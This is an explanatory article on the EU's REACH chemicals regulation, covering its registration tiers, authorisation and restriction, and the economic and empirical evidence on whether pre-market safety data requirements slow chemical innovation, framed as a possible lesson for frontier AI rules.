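# Does mandatory pre-market safety data slow innovation? Evidence from EU chemicals law and what it suggests for frontier AI

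## What does REACH require before a chemical can be sold?

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals. It came into force in June 2007. Since June 2008, companies have had to file safety data before making or importing a substance in the EU at one tonne or more a year, though chemicals already on sale had later deadlines. Industry, regulators and economists have argued ever since about whether this requirement slows innovation. Critics now raise a similar objection to AI rules, as lawmakers have begun to ask developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) for safety evaluations and documentation before release. REACH offers almost two decades of experience with a roughly similar rule, but whether any of that experience applies to AI depends a good deal on what REACH requires and when.

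The answer also depends on whether "harming innovation" means less research, different research, or fewer companies doing research. A rule could easily cause one of these without the others.

### No data, no market

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of REACH, is titled "No data, no market". It prohibits making a substance in the EU or placing it on the market without any registration the law requires. The duty to register starts at one tonne a year, counted separately for each manufacturer or importer, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of the same dye a year without registering it.

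The registration duty applies to substances, not finished products. A paint maker who buys twenty ingredients from EU suppliers is what the law calls a "downstream user" and relies on the suppliers' registrations. Manufactured objects such as chairs or phones, which the law calls "articles", mostly don't need registration either. According to a summary of the law by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, a substance in an article must be registered only if the article is meant to release it in normal use, as a scented eraser releases its perfume. Polymers are exempt, although their building blocks generally are not, and medicines and pesticides are covered by separate rules.

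A firm files a registration dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Its core is a technical dossier, which covers the substance's identity, how the firm makes it, what customers use it for, its hazard classification, advice on safe handling, and summaries of the supporting studies. From ten tonnes a year, the firm must add a chemical safety report, according to *Registration dossier/technical dossier*, a guide from the German accident insurers' federation (DGUV). This report assesses the hazards and, for dangerous substances, describes how workers, consumers and the environment are exposed and how to keep exposure at a safe level.

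REACH requires more testing for chemicals sold in larger volumes. The European Parliament and Council used tonnage as a rough proxy for exposure, reasoning that people are more likely to come into contact with a chemical that firms sell in large quantities. Each higher tonnage band adds another annex of required tests to those for the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year, per firm | Annexes that apply | Examples of what the band adds | Deadline for existing substances |
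|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical properties, irritation tests, a bacterial mutation test, water fleas and algae | 31 May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, short-term fish test | 31 May 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | 90-day animal study, study of harm to the unborn, long-term aquatic tests | 31 May 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | VII to X | Developmental study in a second species, extended reproductive study, sometimes a cancer study | 30 November 2010 |

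A firm that sells 5 tonnes of a new solvent a year must report properties such as melting point, vapour pressure and flammability. It must also test for skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria and acute poisoning by mouth, and check the effect on water fleas and algae and whether microbes readily break the solvent down. A laboratory can do nearly all of this in weeks. If the solvent had been on the market for decades, the firm might need only the data on physical and chemical properties. According to REACHOnline's *Annex VII*, a copy of that part of the law, this applies to existing substances that do not meet the criteria in Annex III. Those criteria cover, for instance, substances that probably cause cancer or persist in living things, and hazardous ones with widespread uses.

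For the 500-tonne solvent, the firm does all the tests required for the lower-volume one. It also gives rats the solvent for 28 days, and usually for 90, and checks for damage to fertility and to the unborn. It exposes fish and water fleas over longer periods, and studies whether the solvent builds up in fish and how it behaves in soil and sediment. It also writes the chemical safety report. A firm may fill some gaps without new experiments by using data on a closely related chemical or by justifying why a test makes no sense for the substance.

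The 500-tonne firm can register and sell its solvent before it runs the Annex IX studies, which are among the longest and most expensive tests. According to REACHOnline's *Annex IX*, the firm must first submit a proposal and a time schedule for the studies. ECHA then decides whether the tests are needed, partly to spare animals. The firm can sell the solvent in the meantime, with interim safety measures in place.

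### Deadlines and shared files

The maker of a new substance must register it before reaching the first tonne. Companies were already selling tens of thousands of existing substances, most with little systematic testing, and nobody could have tested them all at once. The law therefore let firms that pre-registered in 2008 keep selling, and spread registration over the three dates in the table. The deadlines depended on hazard as well as volume. *What applies after 31.5.2018*, from Cyprus's Ministry of Labour, lists the substances due in 2010: everything at 1,000 tonnes or more, known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins from one tonne, and substances very toxic to aquatic life above 100 tonnes.

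Firms that register the same substance must file together. For existing substances, the firms met in a forum, pooled the studies they already had and agreed on who would commission the missing ones. One firm, the lead registrant, submits the shared hazard data. The others join that submission and add their own company details, tonnage and uses. No firm may repeat a test on vertebrate animals that another has already done; it must ask for the existing study and pay a share of its cost. The owners must set that price in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. A firm can opt out of parts of the joint file if joining would be disproportionately expensive or expose confidential information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant about which data to use.

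Data sharing cuts duplicate testing, but a small firm that registers late has to buy access to the data it needs from established competitors. Twelve years after a study summary is submitted to ECHA, later registrants can use it for registration without paying.

### Research below and above the tonne

Laboratory work almost never triggers the registration duty, because chemists exploring a new molecule handle grams or kilograms. Scale-up normally would, because a firm needs several tonnes to run a pilot plant or to let a customer try the material on a production line. REACH therefore exempts "product and process orientated research and development" from registration for five years, provided the firm notifies ECHA of the substance, the quantity it expects to use and the customers taking part. ECHA may extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for substances that are meant for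 medicines or never reach the market. It can also attach conditions, and the material must not reach the general public.

So firms bear the direct cost of registration when they move from trials to ordinary sales, and again when they move up a tonnage band. A firm deciding whether to start a research project still has to consider that later cost. But a claim that REACH makes experiments themselves expensive needs further explanation, and the exemption is the first thing to check when a study reports such an effect.

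### Filing is not approval

The four processes in REACH's name work in very different ways, and much loose talk about the law comes from treating them as one.

Under REACH's registration rule, a firm may sell a chemical once it has submitted complete data. ECHA normally checks completeness within three weeks, and DGUV notes that the firm receives its registration number once the agency finds the dossier complete. Most of the check is automatic, but staff manually review a few matters listed in ECHA's advice to registrants, including the identity of the substance, the firm's reasons for skipping tests, and the chemical safety report. The law excludes any judgement on the quality or adequacy of the data at this point, so registration does not mean that ECHA has found the chemical safe.

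Evaluation comes afterwards. ECHA checks whether selected dossiers comply with the law, and national authorities examine particular substances that worry them. Either review can lead to a demand for more tests. The chemical normally stays on sale during these checks, which cover only some dossiers.

Authorisation is an approval rule, meaning the seller or user needs permission from an authority. It applies to a short list of especially dangerous substances, with no one-tonne threshold. Each has a "sunset date", after which no firm may use it, or sell it for use, without a specific permission. The applicant describes the use, the risks and the possible alternatives, two ECHA committees give opinions, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can grant permission if the firm shows adequate control of the risk or, failing that, if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable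 alternative exists. Permissions come with a review date, so firms may have to justify the use again.

For a restriction, by contrast, a national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, makes the case that a substance poses an unacceptable risk. The Commission then limits or bans the substance across the EU, for all uses or for named ones. Companies must obey the limit but don't have to apply for anything. In July 2026 the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counted eleven restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages.

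Most chemicals on the EU market have only ever been subject to registration, which is a duty to file. Authorisation is much stricter, so studies of the two measure the effects of different requirements.

### Two lists that studies confuse

Substances enter the authorisation process through two lists. The first, the Candidate List, is the public list of substances of very high concern. It covers substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, those that persist and build up in living things, and others of equivalent concern, such as some hormone disruptors. Listing creates information duties but does not ban the substance. A supplier whose article contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight must tell business customers, and must tell consumers within 45 days if they ask.

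The Authorisation List (Annex XIV of REACH) has about 60 entries, drawn from the roughly 250 on the Candidate List. Sunset dates apply only to substances on the Authorisation List.

The steps can be years apart, as they were for DEHP, a plasticiser that makes PVC soft enough for flooring and cable coatings. ECHA put it on the Candidate List in October 2008. The Commission added it to the Authorisation List in February 2011, with a sunset date in February 2015. Authorisation covers use inside the EU but not imported goods that already contain the substance, so a restriction on DEHP in most consumer articles took effect in July 2020.

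A researcher studying whether "listing" pushed firms towards safer plasticisers has to choose one of these dates as the start of the policy. Starting from 2011 makes the estimated effect too small, because firms that switched in 2009, after the first public warning, count as having switched before the policy. Starting from 2008 does not measure the effect of a ban, because DEHP's users then faced only information duties and the prospect of stricter rules.

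### What would have happened otherwise

The larger difficulty in all such studies is that researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, what would have happened without the rule, so they have to estimate it. The most common method in this literature is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by the rule with the change in a group that is not.

Suppose a new registration rule covers solvents but not dyes. In the year before the rule, companies file 50 patents on solvents and 50 on dyes. Some years later, they file 44 on solvents and 47 on dyes. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the drop of six solvent patents to the rule. But dye patents fell by three without any rule, perhaps because of a recession. Difference-in-differences assumes that solvent patents would also have fallen by three without the rule, to 47, so the estimated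 effect is (44 − 50) − (47 − 50) = −3.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. If the recession hurt solvent makers more than dye makers, the method attributes the extra damage to the rule. It can also go wrong when the rule affects the comparison group. If companies moved some chemists from solvents to dyes, and three patents moved with them, solvents would fall by three and dyes would rise by three. The method would then show a loss of six patents, although research had only changed direction and the total had stayed the same.

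REACH is hard to study with this method because its duties took effect at the same time in every EU country. Researchers have to find their comparison group outside the EU, in other industries, or among substances with a later deadline. Substances with later deadlines are an imperfect comparison because firms with a 2018 deadline had known about it since 2006 and could adjust years ahead.

### The revision that did not come

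The main provisions of the law these studies examine are still in force. The Commission announced a revision in October 2020. It was meant to fix poor compliance in registration dossiers, a cumbersome authorisation and restriction system, and imports that break the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers dated 12 June. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of new proposals within the Commission, rejected a first draft on 26 September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In October 2025 the EU's heads of government were still calling for a revision to help the industry compete.

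On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission had dropped the proposed revision of REACH for its current term. The Commission plans instead to make technical changes through secondary legislation, which it can do with a committee of member states and without reopening the law. The Council of the EU reports that ministers discussed how to modernise and simplify the rules on that basis at their June meeting. Agence Europe's *European Ministers agree not to reopen REACH* reports that Germany welcomed the decision, arguing that a revision now would only create uncertainty, while France wanted to update the data requirements for hormone disruptors and PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". In late August The Brussels Times still expected no major change soon (*EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory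 factor*, 2026).

The ministers focused much of their attention on enforcement at the border. The June background note cites 2,603 inspections in 29 European countries, in which one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. European manufacturers who paid for their own dossiers compete with those imports.

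## How could a duty to supply safety data slow innovation, or help it?

A firm that wants to sell a new chemical in the EU has to pay for a safety dossier before it earns anything from sales. Economists can explain how this discourages new products and how it might encourage them, but each explanation fits some chemicals better than others.

### The data cost and the delay

Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy*, a forecast for Germany's environment agency, treated registration as an investment. The firm pays once and can then go on selling the substance. A firm that reasons this way launches a product only if

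V > F + D

Here V is the profit the firm expects from the product, F is the cost of the data, and D is the profit it loses by launching later. To work out V, the firm weights each possible outcome by its likelihood. It also discounts later profits, because a euro in ten years is worth less to the firm than a euro today.

F averaged about 69,000 euros for each substance a firm registered for the 2013 deadline, though costs varied widely, according to *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a consultants' report for the European Commission based on two business surveys. Suppose a product earns 100 euros a tonne after production costs, a realistic margin for a cheap bulk chemical. Ostertag and colleagues assumed a 10% margin on surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents, and the highest-volume surfactants sold for 700 to 1,200 euros a tonne.

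| | 100 tonnes a year | 1,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per year | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Time to earn back €69,000 | 6.9 years | about 8 months |
| Profit lost to a six-month delay | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Break-even, counted from the original launch date | 7.4 years | about 14 months |

Surfactant makers generally wanted their money back within three to five years, according to Ostertag and colleagues, so most would not launch the smaller product. The larger one easily meets that target. A six-month delay adds 7% to the smaller product's burden but 72% to the larger one's. The data cost does not depend on sales, so it matters most for products that sell little, while the cost of delay grows with sales.

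Discounting makes the condition harder to meet. At an interest rate of 10% and with ten years of sales, the smaller product is worth about 61,000 euros, less than the data cost alone. A product then needs sales of about 112 tonnes a year to be worth launching, or just over 120 tonnes with the delay. The second figure assumes that the six months of sales are lost permanently, as they would be if a patent expired on a fixed date. If the ten years of sales start later instead, the firm loses only the interest, which is about 29,000 euros on the larger product rather than 50,000.

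F rises with the tonnage band, but much more slowly than sales do. The survey average was about 35,000 euros below ten tonnes and 81,000 above 1,000 tonnes. A high margin can make up for a small volume, but only up to a point. Ostertag and colleagues describe an importer who earned 13.5% on a substance that cost 9 euros a kilogram, or about 1,200 euros a tonne. With an assumed registration cost of 70,000 euros, the payback period was about six years, which implies sales of roughly ten tonnes a year, and the importer would have dropped the substance.

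A firm just above a threshold can also choose to sell less. *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation* (Ghisetti and Quatraro, 2015) describes producers who cut their volumes to stay below the registration threshold. In the Commission's telephone survey, 9% of firms said they had changed production to reach a lower tonnage band or avoid registration. Their products stayed on the market, but fewer customers could buy them.

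The decision to start a research project comes earlier, and the data cost affects it less. If the project costs R and succeeds with probability s, it is worth starting only if

s × (V − F − D) > R

Firms pay for a dossier only when a project succeeds, so with a one-in-five chance of success, the 69,000-euro cost lowers the expected value of starting a project by about 14,000 euros. REACH's research exemption helps to keep this cost conditional on success. If firms had to supply the data before doing the research, they would pay the full amount for failed projects too.

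### Slower launches, diverted chemists and the risk of listing

ECHA's completeness check is quick, so a long delay must come from the work beforehand, such as running tests and negotiating with other registrants. In the telephone survey, 54% of the firms asked saw no change in the time they needed to bring products to market. About 18% reported a delay of less than six months and 17% a longer one. The six months in the example is more than most firms reported. Firms may also have exaggerated their delays, because many of them disliked the law.

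The 69,000 euros includes the wages of staff who worked on registration, but it leaves out the value of the research they would otherwise have done. A firm that can hire specialists at the going rate avoids this loss, but most companies preferred to train existing staff, including some from research, according to the European Commission report. In its online survey, about a fifth of firms moved research staff to registration temporarily and an eighth did so permanently. Of the 75 firms that estimated how many they had moved, 36% put it at under a tenth of their research staff and 4% at more than half.

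Uncertainty lowers V. On the assumptions above, a product with sales of 150 tonnes a year is worth about 92,000 euros, more than the data cost. If there is an even chance that the authorities will put it on the Candidate List after three years and that customers will then abandon it, its expected value falls to about 65,000 euros, below the data cost, so the firm does not launch. If the firm could wait to see whether the product is listed, it might launch later, and it has a reason to wait because it cannot recover the money it spends on the dossier.

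Companies interviewed for the Commission's report described this kind of hesitation. In industrial gases, a long wait between candidate listing and a final decision could put investors off. Firms that used lead were wary of investing in a replacement because they did not know whether it would be listed next. This uncertainty came from the lists, and a registration dossier can reduce it. A firm that has tested its substance and found that it breaks down quickly in water has less reason to fear listing than one that has never tested.

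### How the data could help

If buyers cannot tell which of two equally effective degreasers harms the nerves of workers who breathe it, they will not pay more for the safer one, and the firm that developed it cannot earn back what it spent. Safety data would let buyers compare the two, which is why Ghisetti and Quatraro describe REACH as partly an information policy, similar to an eco-label, as well as a set of commands.

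Experience in the United States suggests that publishing such information can change what firms do. In the early 1990s, the Toxics Release Inventory required more than 20,000 plants to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews research showing that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures came out later cut their emissions most. However, the inventory covers pollution from plants, and investors could understand a total in pounds more easily than a buyer can understand a toxicology summary. Some industry representatives told the Commission's consultants that the safety data sheets firms pass to their customers were too technical for many companies. In the online survey, 19% of firms said those sheets had stimulated new products, compared with 5% for the registration dossier.

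A common duty also removes the advantage of not testing. A firm that tests voluntarily bears the whole cost and may discover something that drives its customers away, while its rival's untested product appears to have no problems. Each firm may therefore prefer to wait, even if all would be better off with reliable data. When every firm must test, none has to compete with untested products, and firms can more easily pass the cost on in their prices. But this holds only if the rule covers their rivals. One large company complained in the online survey that REACH favours imported articles, which mostly need no registration.

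Finding a hazard early can also save money. Suppose a new product has a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm. The firm loses the 200,000 euros it spent on development if it finds out before launch, but 3 million euros in recalls, reformulation and compensation if it finds out after years of sales. A test that always caught the problem would save 140,000 euros on average, twice the cost of the dossier. If it caught the problem only half the time, the saving would barely cover the cost. The tests for low-volume chemicals leave out many long-term harms.

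A firm that expected to pay the 3 million euros would have reason to test even without a law. The duty therefore saves a firm money mainly when the firm has underestimated the danger. Otherwise, other people benefit. Ostertag and colleagues, for example, looked at the cost of removing PCBs, a group of toxic and long-lasting industrial chemicals, from public buildings in six west German local authorities.

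### The Porter hypothesis

The economist Michael Porter argued more broadly in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) sets out how this could happen. Managers have limited attention and incomplete information, so they miss profitable improvements. A well-designed rule makes them look for these improvements, which may offset part or all of the cost of complying. When the electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals, its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but the replacement improved average quality and lowered operating costs.

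Ambec and colleagues distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, regulation leads to some kind of innovation. The main problem is that the new research may replace other research. One study they review found that a 1% rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in total research spending, but no clear change in the total number of patents. Studies that counted only environmental patents did find an increase. These findings are more consistent with regulation redirecting innovation than increasing the total amount, although patents miss some innovation.

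Under the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, the innovation that regulation prompts often more than pays for the cost of complying. Critics ask why profit-seeking firms would need a law to make them do something profitable. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, accepted that such cases exist but argued that they are rare. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives the figures they used, which were $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 and estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

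Porter and van der Linde pointed to a US government scheme that advised firms on saving energy. Almost 80% of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before they joined. This shows that companies miss some easy savings, but it is weaker evidence about chemicals, where a firm has to invent a substitute rather than buy an existing product. A rule could also help more generally, even if managers overlook nothing. If rivals can copy a cleaner technology, no firm wants to be the first to pay for it, so a rule that makes them all invest could leave them all better off.

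The evidence from environmental regulation is mixed. In one study covered in the review by Ambec and colleagues, a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, regulation led to environmental innovation that improved business results, but by less than the direct cost of the regulation. Another study, of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, found that productivity fell in the first year after rules became stricter and that gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for it. A more recent review, *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024), still reports support for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation can spur innovation, and conflicting results for the strong version, that the benefits of this innovation can exceed the cost of complying. A meta-analysis of 58 papers, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*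 (2024), found that regulation increased green innovation on average. It also supported the "narrow" version, that flexible rules work better than prescriptive ones.

Most of Porter and van der Linde's examples involve pollution, where cutting waste also saves materials. Preparing a registration dossier doesn't save materials, so on its own it is unlikely to lead to large savings. The strong version becomes more plausible when a firm looks for a substitute because of the data or a listing, and the substitute turns out to be better. The companies in the Commission's report more often switched to existing substances that they had earlier rejected because of price or performance. Some sold worse products as a result, including printing inks.

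### Sparing the products already on sale

The cost of safety data has a different effect when only new products need the data. Suppose a firm sells 100 tonnes a year of an old solvent at a profit of 80 euros a tonne, and could replace it with a new, better one that would earn 100 euros a tonne. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the old solvent would earn 80,000 euros and the new one 100,000, so without data costs the firm would switch.

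If only the new solvent needs a 69,000-euro dossier, its profit falls to 31,000 euros and the firm keeps the old one. If both need a dossier, the old solvent's profit falls to 11,000 euros and the firm switches to the new one. A rule that exempts existing products can therefore keep an inferior and possibly more dangerous product on the market. A rival that doesn't sell the old solvent still has to compete on price with a product that has no data cost to recover.

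Something similar happened in American power generation, where air-pollution rules in the 1970s were stricter for new sources than for old ones. Research cited by Ambec and colleagues found that the rules raised the age of electric utilities' equipment. The EU's chemicals rules before REACH also favoured existing products, since firms had to test new substances but could keep selling most old ones untested.

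REACH removed only part of this advantage. Before the registration deadline, the return on an old solvent had to justify the cost of its dossier, just as it did for a new one. Once the firm has paid for the old solvent's dossier, it cannot get the money back, so the choice is again between 80,000 euros from the old solvent and 31,000 from the new one. Now that the last deadline is long past, firms again have to cover the cost of safety data for a new substance, but not for most of its established competitors unless the authorities demand further tests.

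### What "slowing innovation" can mean

The mechanisms above can change the amount of innovation, its direction (such as whether chemists seek a stronger solvent or a less toxic one) or market structure, meaning which firms are left to do the work. A fixed cost can change market structure without changing the other two. For example, if five dye makers with ten research chemists each sell to a company that keeps all fifty on the same projects, the amount and direction of research stay the same, but five firms have become one.

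Researchers need a different measure for each.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Amount of effort | Direction, and whether the research produced anything |
| Patents | Amount of results; direction, if researchers sort patents by hazard or purpose | Improvements that firms never patent |
| New products launched | Amount that reaches buyers; direction, if the hazards are known | Work that never reaches the market, and the quality of each launch |
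| Number of firms | Market structure | Whether the remaining firms do more or less research |

Different measures of innovation can move in opposite directions, even for the same firms. *Trade and Strategic Adjustments to EU Environmental Policy in Italian Industry*, a master's thesis by Mollo (2025), examines manufacturers affected by EU limits on PFOA, a "forever chemical". Their research spending fell, while their intangible assets, such as know-how and intellectual property, grew. Mollo attributes the growth to certification and changes in production processes. Measuring only research spending would miss this investment, but treating all of it as innovation could mistake compliance work for invention.

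People also disagree about what counts as innovation. Official statisticians count any significantly improved product or process, whatever the reason for it, but many companies interviewed for the Commission's report did not count changes they made only to comply with the law. This makes survey answers hard to interpret. For example, 26% of firms in the telephone survey said that REACH had increased their research and development, but only 8% of firms in the online survey did.

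Counts of new molecules also leave out much of the industry's innovation. Ostertag and colleagues cite industry figures that 90% of innovations in speciality chemicals are new formulations of existing substances. Firms don't register mixtures under REACH, so the law affects new formulations mainly through the price and availability of their ingredients.

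## What happened when only new chemicals had to be tested?

From 18 September 1981, the EU rules that preceded REACH required firms to notify the authorities of a new chemical and supply test data before selling it. Chemicals already on the market by that date were exempt from both requirements, and officials listed them in an inventory called EINECS. Nordbeck and Faust (2002), in *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation*, count 100,195 substances in the inventory, about 30,000 of which were sold in volumes above one tonne a year. Over the two decades after 1981, firms brought roughly 2,700 new chemicals to market.

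If this arrangement discouraged new chemicals, launches in the EU should have lagged behind those in countries that required less data. EU launches should then have picked up once REACH put old and new chemicals under the same rule. Researchers have looked for both effects in yearly counts of new chemicals.

### What a new chemical needed

By 2002, each manufacturer had to notify a new chemical from ten kilograms a year, a hundredth of the later REACH threshold. Below one tonne, a reduced dossier was enough. From one tonne a year, or five tonnes in total, the firm had to supply a "base set" of tests, including a 28-day study in rats. Longer-term studies were added at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The base set was roughly what REACH now requires from ten tonnes.

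The Commission put the average cost of a base set at 85,000 euros. For a solvent that sells three tonnes a year for ten years, that comes to about 2.80 euros a kilogram, more than twice the price of a bulk surfactant. A firm with customers for only 900 kilograms a year avoided the base set at first, but needed it in the sixth year, when its total sales passed five tonnes.

Makers of existing chemicals faced no comparable requirement. The EU did not begin collecting data on these substances until 1993, and most firms had to hand over only what they already had. Authorities could require new tests for substances on priority lists, which had 140 entries by 2000. By the end of 2001, they had completed the whole procedure for 11 of these, and nine needed measures to reduce the risk. Firms had little reason to hurry, because they could keep selling a substance during its assessment.

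### The American and Japanese rules

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also treated new chemicals differently from old ones, but it required much less. A firm sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a "premanufacture notice", and the agency had 90 days to look for an unreasonable risk. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, the notice contained mostly formal information because the law did not oblige firms to investigate a chemical's health effects. The EPA could demand tests only if it could substantiate a suspicion about the particular chemical, and the legal bar was fairly high.

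The agency therefore had to infer most hazards by comparing a chemical's structure with those of substances already tested. Early on it had too few test results to do this well. In one 12-year project, the EPA had 651 chemicals tested on fish to build predictive models. Nordbeck and Faust judge that the method became effective only in the late 1980s. Japan took a middle course. Its authorities concentrated on chemicals that persist in the environment, and asked for more extensive tests only if a first test of whether the substance breaks down raised concern.

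Congress reformed the American law in 2016. IACIR's *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* reports complaints from some in the industry that the new version slows market entry. The comparisons below all concern the original law.

### Three times as many chemicals?

The best-known comparison is by Fleischer, Kelm and Palm (2000), who found that firms notified an average of 425 new chemicals a year in the United States, 154 in Japan and 143 in the EU. Fleischer regarded this count as the decisive indicator of how regulation affects innovation. The study concluded that the American system was the most efficient and effective. It recommended that the EU adopt that system or, if the EU kept its base set, raise the threshold from one tonne to ten.

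The averages cover different periods, 1979 to 1999 for the US and 1983 to 1997 for the EU, which matters because annual notifications changed a lot over time. Firms in the EU notified little more than a dozen new substances a year in the early 1980s and about 300 a year by the late 1990s, so the average of 143 is far from the number at either end of the period. American notifications peaked at around 1,000 in 1988, then tended to decline, and were close to the European level by 1999. Nordbeck and Faust, who plotted both series year by year, conclude that the data for the most recent years do not show the American market to be considerably more innovative.

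Lighter American requirements may explain part of the wide gap of the 1980s, but European firms also had more old chemicals to choose from. The US inventory of existing substances listed about 62,000, compared with more than 100,000 in Europe. A European chemist looking for a new dye ingredient was therefore more likely to find one that needed no notification. This effect comes from exempting old products, and its size depends on the length of the exempt list. A count of notifications cannot separate it from the effect of the tests.

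The American figure is also less solid than it looks:

- **Polymers.** The two systems had different rules for polymers, so Fleischer, Kelm and Palm cut the American numbers by a quarter. Without that correction the average would be about 567. One flat percentage for 21 years is a rough adjustment.
- **Chemicals never sold.** An American firm filed its notice before production and did not have to run tests first, so it could file for a chemical that it later decided not to make. A European firm had to pay for a base set, and was more likely to wait until it had customers. Any count of notices, as opposed to chemicals actually made, would overstate American launches.
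- **Thresholds.** The EPA offers a simpler procedure for small volumes, and in 1995 it raised the limit from one tonne to ten tonnes a year. Some of the late fall in American notifications may therefore reflect firms switching to that procedure, which weakens the evidence that the two regions converged.
- **Conflicting data.** For 1991 to 1996, Fleischer, Kelm and Palm give two different American figures for each year. Nordbeck and Faust plotted the higher ones.

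Notifications also measure which new substances reach a market rather than which ones its own industry invents. An American company that wants to sell a new pigment in Europe has to notify it there. Ostertag and colleagues criticise the study for ignoring this. In their own figures for 1994 to 2002, American manufacturers accounted for 22% of the new substances notified in the EU, Japanese ones for 18% and Swiss ones for 13%. Manufacturers from the seven EU countries listed separately made up 41%. A low European count could mean that foreign firms were keeping their new products out of Europe, while European firms launched theirs in America first.

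Fleischer, Kelm and Palm tried three other measures. American firms did better on research productivity and patents, but the study could not establish a statistical link with the rules for new chemicals. The third measure, the number of new products that companies mentioned in their annual reports for 1996 and 1997, did not differ significantly between the three regions. *Regulierungswettbewerb und Innovation in der chemischen Industrie*, Fleischer's follow-up paper from 2001, also relies on a database built from annual reports. Companies decide what to call an innovation in such reports, so this is weak evidence too, but it does not favour the American system.

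Studies of individual companies give better evidence that the design of the EU rule changed behaviour. Staudt and colleagues interviewed experts and studied German chemical firms in the early 1990s. They found that firms had shifted work from new chemicals to new uses of substances on the old list, and had sometimes moved research projects abroad. But the researchers stressed that the rules were one of many influences, and usually not the main one. Case studies can confirm that the shift happened, but they can't measure how many fewer new chemicals firms developed as a result.

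### What REACH changed

REACH relaxed the rules for new chemicals in small volumes and ended the exemption for old ones.

| Yearly sales per firm | New substance, old rules | Existing substance, old rules | New or existing substance, REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | Reduced dossier | Nothing | Nothing |
| 500 kg | Reduced dossier | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 tonnes | Base set | Nothing | Lighter set, without the 28-day animal study |
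| 50 tonnes | Base set | Data the firm already had | Roughly the old base set, plus a safety report |

(For existing substances, the later deadlines and the lighter requirements at small volumes described earlier apply.)

The relief applied to the volumes at which most new chemicals were notified. Ostertag and colleagues report that about 30% of notifications under the old rules were for less than one tonne a year and 58% were for one to ten tonnes. REACH also extended the exemption for new substances used in process development, from one year under the old notification rules to five years or more.

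The Commission had wanted to go further and drop the base set for everything under ten tonnes. Nordbeck and Faust objected that this would remove the test data for nine in ten new chemicals. They also feared that Germany's institute for occupational safety would lose the data behind its published lists of recommended substances, in which the tests had found no dangerous properties. In March 2002 the German government, the chemical industry's association and the chemical workers' union jointly asked for at least a reduced set of data between one and ten tonnes, and the final law contains one.

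The industry association doubted that the relief would matter much. It argued that developing an ordinary industrial chemical only paid off at volumes well above ten tonnes, and fewer than 40 new substances a year reached ten tonnes. The statistics do not show how many of the others were niche products and how many never found the market their makers hoped for. But a firm hoping for a larger market has to pay for the data before it knows whether customers will want more than a few tonnes.

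### Launches after 2008

Companies registered 1,745 new substances between June 2008 and March 2017, or about 195 a year, according to the European Commission's *Annex 5* (2018), part of its review of REACH. The old system had recorded 250 to 350 a year, but it also counted substances below REACH's one-tonne threshold. Excluding those, which made up 30% of the old notifications, leaves 175 to 245 a year, so the rate under REACH is well within the earlier range. ECHA concluded that there was no sign that REACH had worsened the earlier trend, though it added that the figures are hard to compare.

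The rates under the old law and REACH are harder to compare than they look, partly because the older sources use "notifications" and "new substances" almost interchangeably. ECHA's *Registration Statistics*, from October 2017, lists 9,963 notifications under the old law for only 5,293 substances, since several firms could notify the same one. If the figure of 250 to 350 refers to notifications, the old rate above one tonne may have been nearer 95 to 130 substances a year, and the rate would have clearly increased under REACH.

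The count under REACH is also imperfect. ECHA's total for October 2017 was 1,640 new substances, fewer than the Commission had reported seven months earlier, although a running total of launches should not fall. This may be because ECHA counts a substance as existing if any of its registrants does, so a later registration can move a substance from new to existing. There are also errors in the other direction, because the Commission's figure includes some existing substances whose makers had missed pre-registration, though the Commission thought such cases were rare.

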